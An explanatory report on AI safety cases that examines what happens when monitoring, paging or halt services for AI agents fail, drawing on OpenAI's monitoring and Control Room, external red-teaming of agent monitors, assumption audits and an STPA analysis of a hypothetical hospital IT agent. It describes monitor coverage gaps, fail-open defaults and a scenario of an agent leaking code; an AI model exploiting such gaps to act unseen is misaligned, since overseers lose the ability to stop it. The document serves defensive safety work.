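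That last property answers the third question for the halt service, which fails closed. A safety case should still specify what counts as "down". Control Room might be running normally while a broken link cuts it off from one group of machines, and those machines should stop too.

If Control Room fails closed, a fault in it halts every job across the research programme, and researchers will want a way to override it. The safety case then also depends on who can use the override and how long it lasts. If an engineer switched it on and forgot to switch it off, the system would fail open.

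The 35 seconds start only after a decision has been made. Under the August targets, OpenAI might take up to an hour to decide, so a safety case that cites only the 35 seconds would leave out nearly all of the delay.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training takes place offline and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. This stop depends on a working monitor, because a monitor that has failed detects nothing and the job continues. Under Control Room's rule, the monitor's failure itself triggers the stop. A reader who sees "stops automatically" in a safety document should find out whether a monitor failure would also stop the job.

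### A framework with room for assumptions

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a natural place to record infrastructure assumptions. When the company accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". The loss of a monitor and a gap in the night rota are both reasonably foreseeable. The framework doesn't mention either, but an auditor could ask for a particular model's record and check whether it includes them.

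The rules on updating that record mostly concern the model. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI promises to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the risk. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident. It also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. OpenAI could halve its night staff without changing a model's capabilities. The general promise might still require an update, but only if someone realised the staffing change had weakened the case.

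OpenAI's framework has a similar gap in how it treats "loss of control", which it defines as risks from the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A broken shutdown service fits that definition. But the framework's three risk tiers measure how capable, autonomous and deceptive the model is, so the model would stay in the same tier even if the shutdown service failed for a week.

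Searching a framework for words such as "availability", "outage" and "backup" is a quick way to start, but the reader then has to check what each word refers to. OpenAI promises to maintain the "availability of its critical assets", but the assets it lists are model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and customer data, not monitors. The framework also cites SOC 2 audits, in which an outside accountant examines a company's controls. Availability is an optional part of these audits, so a reader would need to know whether OpenAI's audits included it and whether they covered the safety monitors.

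The framework partly covers staffing and fallbacks. OpenAI has response teams and round-the-clock incident response (printed as "27/7/365"). It can also learn of incidents from employees, users, regulators and the press. These channels would still exist if the automated monitor failed, but they would probably be far too slow to stop an agent that acts every few seconds.

### What a customer's safety case can rely on

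A company that builds an agent on OpenAI's models may want to count OpenAI's monitoring as one of its own safeguards. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of documentation for software developers, states the limits of that monitoring unusually openly. The monitoring is asynchronous, meaning it reviews the agent's reasoning and actions without making the agent wait. An action may therefore be complete before the monitor identifies a problem, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it.

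Coverage depends on how the customer's software sends its requests. For models that the system covers, OpenAI monitors requests sent through its Responses API. It can stop a conversation automatically only if the software uses one of three methods of preserving context; otherwise, the customer can only get alerts. The system doesn't cover requests sent through the older Chat Completions API, although other safety checks still apply. A programmer who changes how an agent stores its conversation history could therefore remove the automatic stop without changing anything labelled as a safety feature. The safety case should name the API and the method of preserving context.

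Alerts also depend on the customer's systems. OpenAI sends the customer's server a message containing only an identification number, and the server must use an authorised key to fetch the details. If the server is down or the key lacks the right permission, staff may not learn what the alert was about. One field in the alert shows whether OpenAI has registered a block. OpenAI warns that this doesn't confirm that execution stopped, and tells customers to check their own records. The warning seems sensible given the September incident.

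The documentation doesn't explain how a customer would find out that the monitoring was down. When the monitor blocks a request, the customer's software receives an error. The software receives a normal reply when the monitor finds nothing wrong, and perhaps also when the monitor isn't running. OpenAI advises customers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. If the agent has to wait for that approval, the safeguard would still work during a monitoring outage, as long as the customer's own approval system stayed up.

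The table rates these documents on the third question, what happens when a service is down. A dash means the rule or system in that row is not meant to deal with that service.

| Document, rule or system | Monitor lost | Paging or staff lost | Halt service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August announcement | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| September rule on unacknowledged alerts | – | Stated: the run pauses | – |
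| Control Room | – | – | Stated: model output stops |
| *Frontier Governance Framework* | Partly stated: people can also report incidents | Partly stated: round-the-clock response, without staffing levels | Silent |
| Customer documentation | Silent | Partly stated: alerts are not a complete record | Partly stated: a registered block may not have stopped the work |

The fourth question gets fewer answers. The August announcement, the governance framework and the customer documentation report no test in which someone switched off the monitor, the paging or the halt service. The August announcement describes continuous testing against simulated attacks, and the framework mentions red teaming and penetration testing, in which experts try to break in. In October, OpenAI also described testing its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Such tests can show that a running monitor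 recognises bad behaviour, but not what the AI does without the monitor.

### How much of the activity the monitor sees

A working monitor can still miss activity it was never connected to. Developers sometimes publish a coverage figure, and readers need to know what it is a percentage of. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported OpenAI's March 2026 figure that less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic was outside monitoring, mainly in bespoke or local setups. In August, OpenAI wrote that its earlier monitoring had not applied to all inference and training runs that used tools. Both statements can be true because coding agents are only part of what OpenAI runs, so a safety case for a training run could not use the March figure.

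A monitoring coverage figure may also omit downtime. If a monitor covers 99.9% of traffic on an ordinary day but is down for one whole day a year, the outage leaves nearly another 0.3% of the year's traffic unmonitored, about three times the original 0.1% gap. A reader should ask whether the developer counted downtime.

OpenAI let outsiders examine the question in more depth. For three weeks in July and August, an employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the internal monitoring system. Rein and Kaufman (2026) explain in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that one of their main tasks was to estimate what fraction of agent activity was monitored. They had access to OpenAI's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen staff. Their 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and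 security staff remains internal. It covers the system as it stood on 21 July, before OpenAI finished the changes announced in August, so even someone allowed to read it would need newer figures.

Control Room may make coverage easier to measure, because OpenAI connects every research inference workload to it. Staff could compare a complete list of running workloads with those the monitor covers, and find any that were never connected. This comparison would miss any workload absent from the list, so someone should occasionally start a harmless job outside the usual route and check whether it appears there.

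METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* is a useful check on the company's own account. METR considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

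How much an outage matters depends on why METR agreed. If it agreed because the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion can still hold when the monitor is down for a day. As models improve, that argument weakens and developers have to rely more on safeguards. A later safety case may then depend on statements about monitoring that mattered little in an earlier one, so developers should re-examine those statements before reusing them.

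### Oversight that a developer asserts but does not show

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro also rested mainly on the model's limits, specifically its inability to scheme. The external reviewers constructed counter-cases, or arguments that the safety claim might be false, and the second was that DeepMind had asserted human oversight without showing it. Without details of that oversight, a reader can't tell how it is staffed, because "human oversight" could mean an engineer who glances at an agent's work now and then or a dedicated team on a rota.

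Readers can easily miss that a developer has asserted human oversight without supporting evidence, because the assertion is often true. Staff probably were reviewing some of the model's work. To support a safety claim, the developer has to show which actions staff review, how quickly they do so, and what the AI may do while nobody is available. A staff rota and a month of response times would be better evidence than a statement that human judgement is important.

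The December 2025 rating of twelve companies' frameworks found weaknesses well beyond assumptions, with overall scores from 8% to 35%. The raters compared the frameworks' contents with good practice in risk management, so a low score doesn't measure how dangerous a company's models are. The most relevant criterion here is the one on underlying assumptions. One framework earned half marks on it without naming any assumptions, which seems generous, since someone on duty during an outage can't act on an unnamed assumption. Even a full score wouldn't show that the developer had thought about power or paging.

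### When silence is reasonable

Developers have good reasons to leave some of this out. A public list of the services a monitor depends on would show an attacker which one to take down first. It might also help an AI model avoid oversight, since models read public documents. Company announcements are also not safety cases, so readers should not expect them to include operational details such as staff rotas. The 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring shows that a developer can hold far more detail than it publishes.

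An omission from a safety document is hard to interpret, even in hindsight. OpenAI's August announcement did not cover the loss of the halt service, but the November description of the Control Room did. A reader in August could not have known whether OpenAI had already built protection against that loss, was still working on it or had not thought of it. The failed shutdown in September suggests that at least one automatic stop was not yet dependable.

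The security argument for silence is also strongest for systems that fail open, meaning that the AI carries on when its monitor fails. Outsiders most need to know about these systems, but publishing that they fail open would give attackers a reason to target the monitor. A developer whose AI stops when the monitor fails can publish that fact at little risk, because an attacker who disables the monitor only halts the AI.

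Withheld material can also count against the developer. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. According to 卜, OpenAI's September guidelines would open safety cases to internal oversight bodies and give auditors enough access to verify them. People with that access can ask the four questions without publishing the answers. Developers could safely publish some answers, such as the date of the last test with the monitor switched off or the share of the past year in which monitoring was running.

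A company about to deploy an agent can't always wait for its vendor to explain what happens when monitoring fails. Without that explanation, the company should assume in its safety case that the monitoring can disappear without warning, and show how it would find out and what the agent could do in the meantime.

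## Auditing a safety case for unstated assumptions

People who can read a full safety case and question the staff who run its safeguards don't have to rely on what a developer chooses to publish. They can audit the case, starting from each claim and working down to the services that must be running for the claim to hold. The audit has six steps:

1. List every claim that relies on a safeguard.
2. Trace each safeguard to the services, people and contracts it needs, and then to what those need.
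3. Suppose each assumption is false, and ask whether the claim survives.
4. Rank the assumptions by how much depends on them and how easily they could fail.
5. Enter the important ones in a register, each with its evidence, its owner and a warning sign.
6. Change the argument or the system wherever nobody can support an assumption.

### An AI agent in a hospital group's IT department

A hypothetical hospital group uses an AI agent to maintain its IT systems. The agent installs updates, renews security certificates, opens accounts for new staff and moves data between servers, making 600 changes an hour in total. An outside vendor's model scores each change for risk before it takes effect. The system holds the riskiest 1%, about six an hour, and a paging service alerts the one reviewer on duty, who approves or rejects them. Staff can stop the agent with a halt service. The agent, the vendor's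 model, the reviewer, the paging service and the halt service all log in through the same identity service.

The top claim of the group's safety case is that the agent will not complete a change that seriously disrupts patient care. Three smaller claims support it: the vendor's model scores every change, a trained person decides on every risky one, and staff can stop the agent at any time. The main evidence is a trial in which the vendor's model flagged nearly all the harmful changes testers planted.

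A single routine change can do a great deal of damage, and the hospital group's agent makes ten changes a minute. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives two examples that involved no AI. In July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

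### Listing the claims

An auditor can start with words such as "every" and "any time", as in the five-line argument, but also needs to check how the claims fit together. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a method for writing and challenging safety cases. Under this method, the smaller claims should, as far as possible, guarantee the larger one. They rarely do so alone, so the safety case's author has to add a side-claim that explains why they are enough.

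*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a claim that a developer can detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI offline within seven days. Three smaller claims cover monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out the emergency shutdown. Together they support the seven-day limit only if staff start each task as soon as the previous one ends. Writing this assumption down as a side-claim lets a reader ask what might cause a delay, such as a message that never reaches the shutdown team.

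The hospital group's argument also needs the side-claim that no change takes effect without a score and no held change takes effect without a person's decision. Nobody had written this down, and some changes do take effect without a score.

### Tracing what each safeguard needs

The auditor next asks what each safeguard needs to work, using the list of services from the five-line argument (power, network, computing, identity, logging, staff and vendors), and then asks what each of those services needs. The auditor can stop tracing at a service whose loss would also stop the agent and everything the agent has started. The auditor can also stop where a supplier provides good evidence, or where the safety case openly excludes an event such as war.

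El Badaoui, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA*, offer a checklist they developed for road safety. For every command or piece of feedback, they ask whether it is available when needed, timely and accurate, who has the authority to issue or override it, and under what conditions people can rely on it. They turn each answer into a sentence about who assumes what. For the halt service, one such sentence would be "The night reviewer assumes that the halt command works when the identity service is down." The safety case depends on this assumption, though few engineers would sign it. The question about authority is just as useful, because a night reviewer who has to wake a manager before halting the agent can't stop it "at any time".

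Unstated assumptions also show up in the choices people have made. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) advise looking at what a plan commits people to do and asking what must be true for that to make sense. They find choices more revealing than aspirations. The hospital group's decision to have one reviewer on duty makes sense only if held changes keep arriving at about six an hour. Its promise of "highly trained reviewers" reveals little, since any plan would call for them.

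In the hospital group, tracing turns up three problems:

- The software that connects the agent to the vendor's model has a default setting that lets a change through if no score arrives within ten seconds, so the system fails open.
- All the safeguards need the identity service, but the agent can keep working in a session it opened earlier.
- The agent's own job includes changing network and login settings, so it could disable its safeguards through an ordinary mistake.

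An auditor can find further entries with STPA, which examines each command and its feedback in turn.

### Supposing each assumption is false

RAND, a US research institute, developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army, whose planners had been extrapolating trends. The end of the Cold War had made the future much harder to predict. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. They call it important if its failure would force the organisation to change those plans significantly. For example, the Army's assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective counted as important. Its assumption that it would fight alongside allies did not, even though it had spent heavily on preparing to do so, because its plans would still work if it had to fight alone on one occasion. Dewar calls important assumptions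 "load-bearing" in a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*.

Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, expresses a similar idea in logic. If A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions, S is the system's design and R is the safety requirement, the safety case should establish

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows from the assumptions and the design together. An auditor can delete one assumption at a time and check whether R still follows. If the hospital group's reviewers can work from home, the claims survive without the assumption that the main office has power. They don't survive without the assumption that the identity service is working.

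Deleting assumptions one at a time can miss a single fault that breaks several of them. If the paging service fails, the reviewer can still watch the list of held changes on a screen, and if the screen fails, the paging service still works, but a network fault could disable both.

*Assurance 2.0* recommends writing a counter-case, an argument that the safety claim is false. For the hospital group, it might start with the identity service failing at 2 am. The vendor's model can't renew its login, so it stops returning scores, and each change goes ahead after ten seconds. The reviewer gets no alerts, which seems normal at first because alerts usually come about ten minutes apart. At 3 am a ward reports that it can't open patient records, and the reviewer tries to stop the agent but can't log in to the halt service. By then the agent has made about 600 unscored changes, including perhaps six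 that the system would normally have held.

Every reason for doubt that the auditors find becomes a defeater, a recorded reason why part of the argument might be wrong. Barrett and colleagues describe three kinds:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a log that shows 40 unscored changes last month.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The trial of the vendor's model, for instance, may have taken place only in office hours.
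- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but challenges what the author infers from it. A trial can show that the vendor's model recognises harmful changes, but not that it will be reachable at 2 am.

Missing infrastructure assumptions will often appear as undercutting defeaters, because the test results are usually valid for the conditions tested. Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. A single unanswered question about the identity service therefore leaves the hospital group's top claim unsupported.

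### Ranking by consequence and fragility

In Assumption-Based Planning, an assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. The auditor therefore has to choose a period, such as the year until the next full review. Assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable go to the top of the list.

Estimates of how likely an assumption is to fail can be badly wrong. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, gives the example of the lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787. Engineers had estimated one failure in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, suggests asking only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life, then considering every assumption that could and prioritizing them by the severity of the possible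 harm.

Leveson's rule works well for deciding which infrastructure assumptions to list, but it is less help with ordering a long list, since nearly every service could plausibly fail within a year. Logins, networks and paging services fail often enough to leave records, which new aircraft batteries did not have, so it seems reasonable to order the list by severity and outage records.

Dewar and colleagues set no maximum length for the list, though they say that "2,000 is clearly too many". They prefer to include too much at first, and want an organisation's leaders to approve any cuts. In a safety audit, the person who signs the case should approve them. Ranking seems to help. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of hospital studies, describes one in which staff identified 102 risks and, by their own estimate, the top 20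 recommendations covered about 75% of the total risk.

The identity service comes first for the hospital group because losing it disables the scoring, the reviewer and the halt service at once. Night staffing is a close second. It supports fewer claims, but one sick reviewer is enough to make it fail.

### The assumption register

An assumption register records the basis for each important assumption and the warning signs that it is failing. Leveson calls these signs leading indicators, and wants each one documented with the assumption it tests, how and when someone will check that assumption, and what to do if it has failed.

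Leveson illustrates the need with the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. The designers of the aircraft's collision-avoidance system had assumed that two air traffic controllers would be on duty. The Swiss centre handling the aircraft had not had two on duty at night for some time. Maintenance had also disabled the controller's audible conflict alert, and the controller did not know. Counting the nights with only one controller would have given a warning well before the accident.

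Six entries from the hospital group's register might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence so far | Owner | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change takes effect without a score | None; the default setting lets unscored changes through | Head of IT operations | The log shows more changes than scores | Pause the agent |
| The identity service works whenever the agent is running | Uptime records; nobody has tested its loss | Identity team leader | An automatic test login to the halt service fails | Disconnect the agent's servers by hand |
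| A trained reviewer is on duty and free to act all night | The rota, but no response times | Service desk manager | At noon, that night's shift has no name on it | Pause the agent for the shift |
| About six changes an hour need review | The average for an ordinary month | Lead reviewer | The queue of held changes keeps growing | Slow the agent and call a second reviewer |
| The halt service stops the agent and every job it has scheduled | One daytime drill with no jobs waiting | Platform engineer | In a drill, the log shows a change after the halt | Cancel the jobs on each system by hand |
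| The vendor's model and the paging service use different cloud hosts | None; the vendor has not named its suppliers | Contracts manager | Either company announces a new host | Plan for losing both together |

The fourth entry could fail without an outage. If the vendor updated its model and the share of held changes rose to 3%, the reviewer would face 18 an hour, or one every three minutes and 20 seconds.

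A warning sign should measure what a safeguard does and not depend on the safeguard's own report of its health. Rushby describes an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005 because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one the system rated healthier could not send commands to the pumps. The backups never started because the computers' status signals showed that at least one was still working. The register's first entry avoids this problem by comparing two counts in the hospital group's own log instead of relying on the vendor's status page.

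Deadlines also make assumptions easier to check. Nobody can ever show that "the reviewer will answer eventually" is false, because the answer might still come. If the claim includes a time limit, a computer can check it. Other assumptions, such as that the night reviewer's training is up to date, have no live signal. For these, El Badaoui and colleagues recommend periodic audits and checks of records.

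The response column mostly contains what Dewar calls hedging actions, which prepare for an assumption's failure. Shaping actions make the failure less likely. In Dewar's example, someone has an unreliable car and an important dinner to get to. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. For the hospital group, a second identity server is a shaping action, and a way to stop the agent without logging in is a hedging action.

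Leveson wants organisations to agree on responses in advance, because people under pressure tend to explain warnings away. An audit of the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, two years before the 1984 gas leak, found safety devices that were inadequate or did not work, and the company never made sure that anyone fixed them. When staff turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, they also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. An owner under pressure to keep the hospital group's agent running might be tempted to do the same with a warning threshold, so an independent group may need to do the monitoring, as Leveson suggests.

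### Changing the argument

When nobody can support an assumption, the group can redesign the system or narrow the claim so that the assumption is no longer needed. For example, it can change the default setting so that unscored changes wait, or give the halt service an emergency login that bypasses the identity service. If it can't staff every night, it can replace "a trained person decides on every risky change" with "the agent runs only while a trained person is on duty", and enforce that with a timer.

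Each repair adds its own assumptions. The emergency login works only if someone on the night shift can find the password and it is still valid. If unscored changes wait, the hospitals have to manage without them, and one of those changes might renew the certificate that lets wards see laboratory results. The auditors therefore need to repeat the earlier steps for whatever has changed, and the group needs to calculate how long its hospitals can wait for a change.

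Removing an assumption is usually better than collecting more evidence for it. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the whole, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each part, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. The calculation treats the parts as independent, and assumptions about shared infrastructure often aren't, but it shows how quickly small doubts add up in a long argument.

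### How audits go wrong

Auditors often share the beliefs of the people who write a safety case. Barrett and colleagues note that those people want to show that the system is safe, and recommend using challengers, first from inside the organisation and then from outside, to find flaws. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the defence and the prosecution largely cancel out. They also cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch.

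The biases will not cancel if both sides have always worked in offices where the login service never fails. The hospital group should invite a night reviewer, a network engineer and whoever negotiated the vendor's contract. Dewar suggests showing newcomers the list and telling them it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of, since a fresh reader often notices an obvious omission.

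Auditors can also test whether the person who will approve the deployment understands the safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether decision-makers can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the case. They propose this partly because AI tools can now write a coherent case that nobody involved understands. They have not yet tried these checks on real decision-makers. A simple check would be to ask the hospital group's chief executive what the agent does when the identity service fails.

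Vendors are a harder problem because they may not reveal their own suppliers. In the same paper, Barrett and colleagues report that frontier AI developers do not currently give customers safety cases that the customers could build into their own. The hospital group's vendor may therefore be unable to get answers from the developer whose model it uses. The group can ask the vendor to name its hosts and subcontractors in confidence, and can require it by contract to announce changes. If the vendor refuses, the register should show "no evidence", as the sixth entry does.

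Lists also grow too long to use. Just before the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month, and according to Leveson none of them helped predict the accident. Her team later analysed the programme's new safety organisation and listed 250 risks, most of which did not need continual monitoring. The hospital group can keep its register short by continually monitoring warning signs only for load-bearing assumptions and checking the others once or twice a year.

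Even a good register becomes outdated. The designers of the collision-avoidance system assumed that air traffic would reach a certain density by 1990 and not exceed it for the next 20 years. They wrote this down, so anyone could see when to check it again. Most infrastructure assumptions have no such date, so the hospital group should link each entry to events that could change it, such as a new contract, a revised rota or a server move. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for continuous verification of frontier AI companies that updates automatically as their systems change. This would suit the entries that a computer can check.

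### How much do these audits find?

No published study appears to have measured how many infrastructure assumptions an audit of an AI safety case finds or misses. The closest evidence, from other fields, suggests that a single audit misses a lot.

The most useful study, *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014), compared two workshops held on the same day about a London service for patients taking blood-thinning drugs. Each had five participants with the same mix of jobs, the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service's tasks. One group found 61 risks in two hours using a quick what-if method, and the other found 72 in six hours using a more detailed one. Each group missed more than half of the risks the other found, and neither list overlapped much with problems already known from past incidents and staff interviews.

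Because the groups differed in both people and method, the study can't show which mattered more. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which two groups used the same method on the same process and still identified few of the same risks, so the people probably matter a great deal.

Some of the methods' developers have reported their own results. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the Army's plan, eight of them unstated, and in the sample they published, only the unstated ones were arguably important. Dewar later wrote that a typical application finds at least one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, but conceded that it is hard to measure how many surprises the method has prevented. Leveson reports that a method based on STPA produced 43 warning signs at a drinking-water plant, of which 37 were new to the staff and 14 were adopted. These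 results show that audits find things people had missed, but they don't show how much the audits failed to find.

The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case, which also found gaps, took six people about one day a week for three months. They read the case separately before analysing it together, which helps stop one person's view from shaping everyone else's.

AI models can list defeaters much faster than people can, but early results are mixed. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) asked ChatGPT and Gemini to find defeaters in the claims of one engineering project. The models missed the defeater Bloomfield considered most important, though they found its general type. Bloomfield also warned that long, persuasive lists can bury the important points and replace thinking. Newer models may well do better. Published checklists could help both people and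 models, though *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) leaves testing its categories with users to future work.

A better test would use a safety case whose gaps are known. *CoDefeater* (2024) did this for general defeaters, testing language models on two cases with 103 and 20 recorded defeaters. For infrastructure, researchers could delete known dependencies from a written case and count how many the auditors identify.

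Until then, the hospital group can estimate how many assumptions it has missed with a method that biologists use to count fish. Two teams audit the case separately. If one finds 20 assumptions, the other finds 18 and nine appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 18 ÷ 9, or 40. Together the teams have found 29, so about 11 are still missing. Bloomfield tried the method on the two models' lists and estimated a total of about 70 defeaters from a list of about 40, but called the figures speculative. The method assumes that the teams search independently. If they share blind spots, their lists will overlap too much, so the true number missing is probably higher than the estimate.

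## Using STPA to find what goes wrong when a service is lost

An audit starts from the claims in a safety case, so it can miss a dependency that isn't in any of them. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts from the commands that are supposed to keep a system safe. The analyst takes one command at a time, works out when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it or give it late, and then looks for possible causes. Nancy Leveson's group at MIT developed the method for aerospace, and engineers now also use it for cars, railways and defence. It is based on the idea that accidents happen when a process is inadequately controlled, which is possible even when every part works as designed.

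### The four steps

The first step is to list losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people responsible will not accept. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For the hospital group's IT agent, the losses might be harm to a patient and permanent loss of patient data. Three hazards could lead to them:

- H-1: The agent is making changes that nobody has scored for risk.
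- H-2: A clinical system is stuck halfway through a change.
- H-3: Urgent maintenance is overdue.

Hazards can last for some time before they do damage. The agent might make unscored changes for an hour before one of them cuts a ward off from its records, and staff can use that hour to notice and act.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. In the hospital group, the reviewer commands the agent through the halt service and learns about the agent from pages, the list of held changes, the log and phone calls from wards. Each controller has a process model, its belief about the state of whatever it controls.

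*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) lists four conditions for control, taken from the cyberneticist W. R. Ashby: a goal, a means of acting, a model of the process and a way to observe it. An outage usually removes the means of acting or the way to observe. When observations stop, the controller's model goes out of date, but the controller may keep relying on it.

The third step is to find unsafe control actions by asking how each command could lead to a hazard. The fourth is to write loss scenarios, which explain why someone would give an unsafe command or why a correct command would not work.

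### Four ways to get "halt the agent" wrong

Suppose the hospital group has adopted the first warning sign in its assumption register, so the reviewer is paged whenever the log shows more changes than scores. The reviewer's main command is "halt the agent".

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The reviewer does not halt the agent while unscored changes are taking effect | H-1 |
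| Given when it causes harm | The reviewer halts the agent halfway through moving a patient database | H-2 |
| Wrong time | Too late: the reviewer halts the agent 20 minutes after scoring fails. Too early: the reviewer halts it just before it renews a certificate that expires at midnight | H-1, H-3 |
| Wrong duration | Too short: the reviewer restarts the agent before scoring works again. Too long: the agent stays halted until certificates expire | H-1, H-3 |

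The table shows that if scoring fails while the agent is moving a database, halting the agent and leaving it running are both unsafe. A reviewer should not have to resolve this conflict during the outage, so the designers need to provide a third option, such as letting the agent finish the move and then stopping it.

### Tracing the causes

Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, teach the fourth step with a similar command. In their example, an engineer should return a faulty online service to its previous version, but the service stays faulty. They sort the possible reasons into four classes: the engineer has the right information but does not act, the engineer's information is wrong or missing, the command does not reach the service, or the service receives the command but does not respond. The same classes work for the hospital group.

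**Lost feedback.** A fault stops new entries from reaching the log, but the agent can still make changes without it. The warning sign compares two counts that both come from the log. They stop rising together and still match, so nobody is paged. The reviewer believes that scoring is working because the last information they received showed that it was. In the exercise by Thomas and colleagues, the equivalent causes include a monitoring system that is down and test requests that never reach the broken part of the service.

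In one scenario, the log works and the system sends a page, but the page waits in the paging company's queue for 20 minutes. Meanwhile the agent makes about 200 unscored changes, including perhaps two that the system would normally have held. A page can also arrive on time and still go unread. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) covers alerts that go to the wrong group and alert storms that bury the important message. A network fault at a hospital would probably set off many alerts besides the one about the agent.

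**An absent reviewer.** The page arrives promptly, but nobody acts on it. The reviewer may be ill, or two teams may share the night duty and each believe the other is on call, a scenario Klein and colleagues use. STPA treats this as a problem with the controller because the information did arrive, so paying for a faster paging service would not help.

When the identity service is down, as in the audit's counter-case, the halt service rejects the reviewer, so the halt command never arrives. Google's engineers face a similar problem when the system that installs new software fails, because they need that same system to restore the old version.

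In the remaining class, the agent receives the command and stops, but jobs that it scheduled earlier continue to run.

STPA examines one command at a time, so scenarios involving the same shared service can end up many pages apart. Once the list of scenarios is complete, the analyst should sort it by service. For the hospital group, this would show the same dependence on the identity service that the audit found.

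### The requirements

Each scenario leads to at least one requirement. The group can set the time limits once it has worked out how long its hospitals can cope.

1. The agent pauses if the scoring model or the log has sent no "still running" signal within a set time.
2. If nobody acknowledges a page in time, the system pages a second person and then pauses the agent. The timer does not depend on the paging company.
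3. The agent works only while one named person has recently confirmed being on duty.
4. Staff can halt the agent without the identity service, and the halt screen shows "stopped" only after the hospital systems confirm that no new changes are arriving.
5. A halt finishes or reverses the current step and cancels scheduled jobs.
6. The agent restarts only when scoring works and a person has checked the unscored changes.
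7. While the agent is halted, staff receive a list of maintenance that is about to fall due.

The requirements also introduce new commands, and each one needs to go through the third and fourth steps. For instance, a brief network fault could repeatedly trigger the automatic pause in requirement 1 until the maintenance backlog becomes dangerous.

### An STPA of a safety case sketch

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then pursued one loss, that of intellectual property, and one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. The published tables cover four control actions and 15 ways they could go wrong. Mylius traced four of those 15 ways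 to one loss scenario each, chosen as a cross-section, and gives no total for the full analysis.

In one scenario, staff shut the agent down late. They detect an attempted leak but keep the agent running because the company wants the research finished, and the security team lacks the authority to overrule them. In another, a program orders the agent's memory cleared, but a bug stops this from working properly and nothing checks the result. The other two concern a human auditor's judgement and the agent's use of file storage.

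Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, particularly organisational pressures and missing feedback. The study is only weak evidence for this, because the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and no second team analysed the same system without STPA for comparison. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

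None of the four published scenarios involves an outage. An outage could easily have caused the late shutdown, since a failed paging service delays a shutdown just as commercial pressure does. An analyst who finds one convincing reason for a late command may stop looking, so it helps to check every unsafe control action against the audit's list of services.

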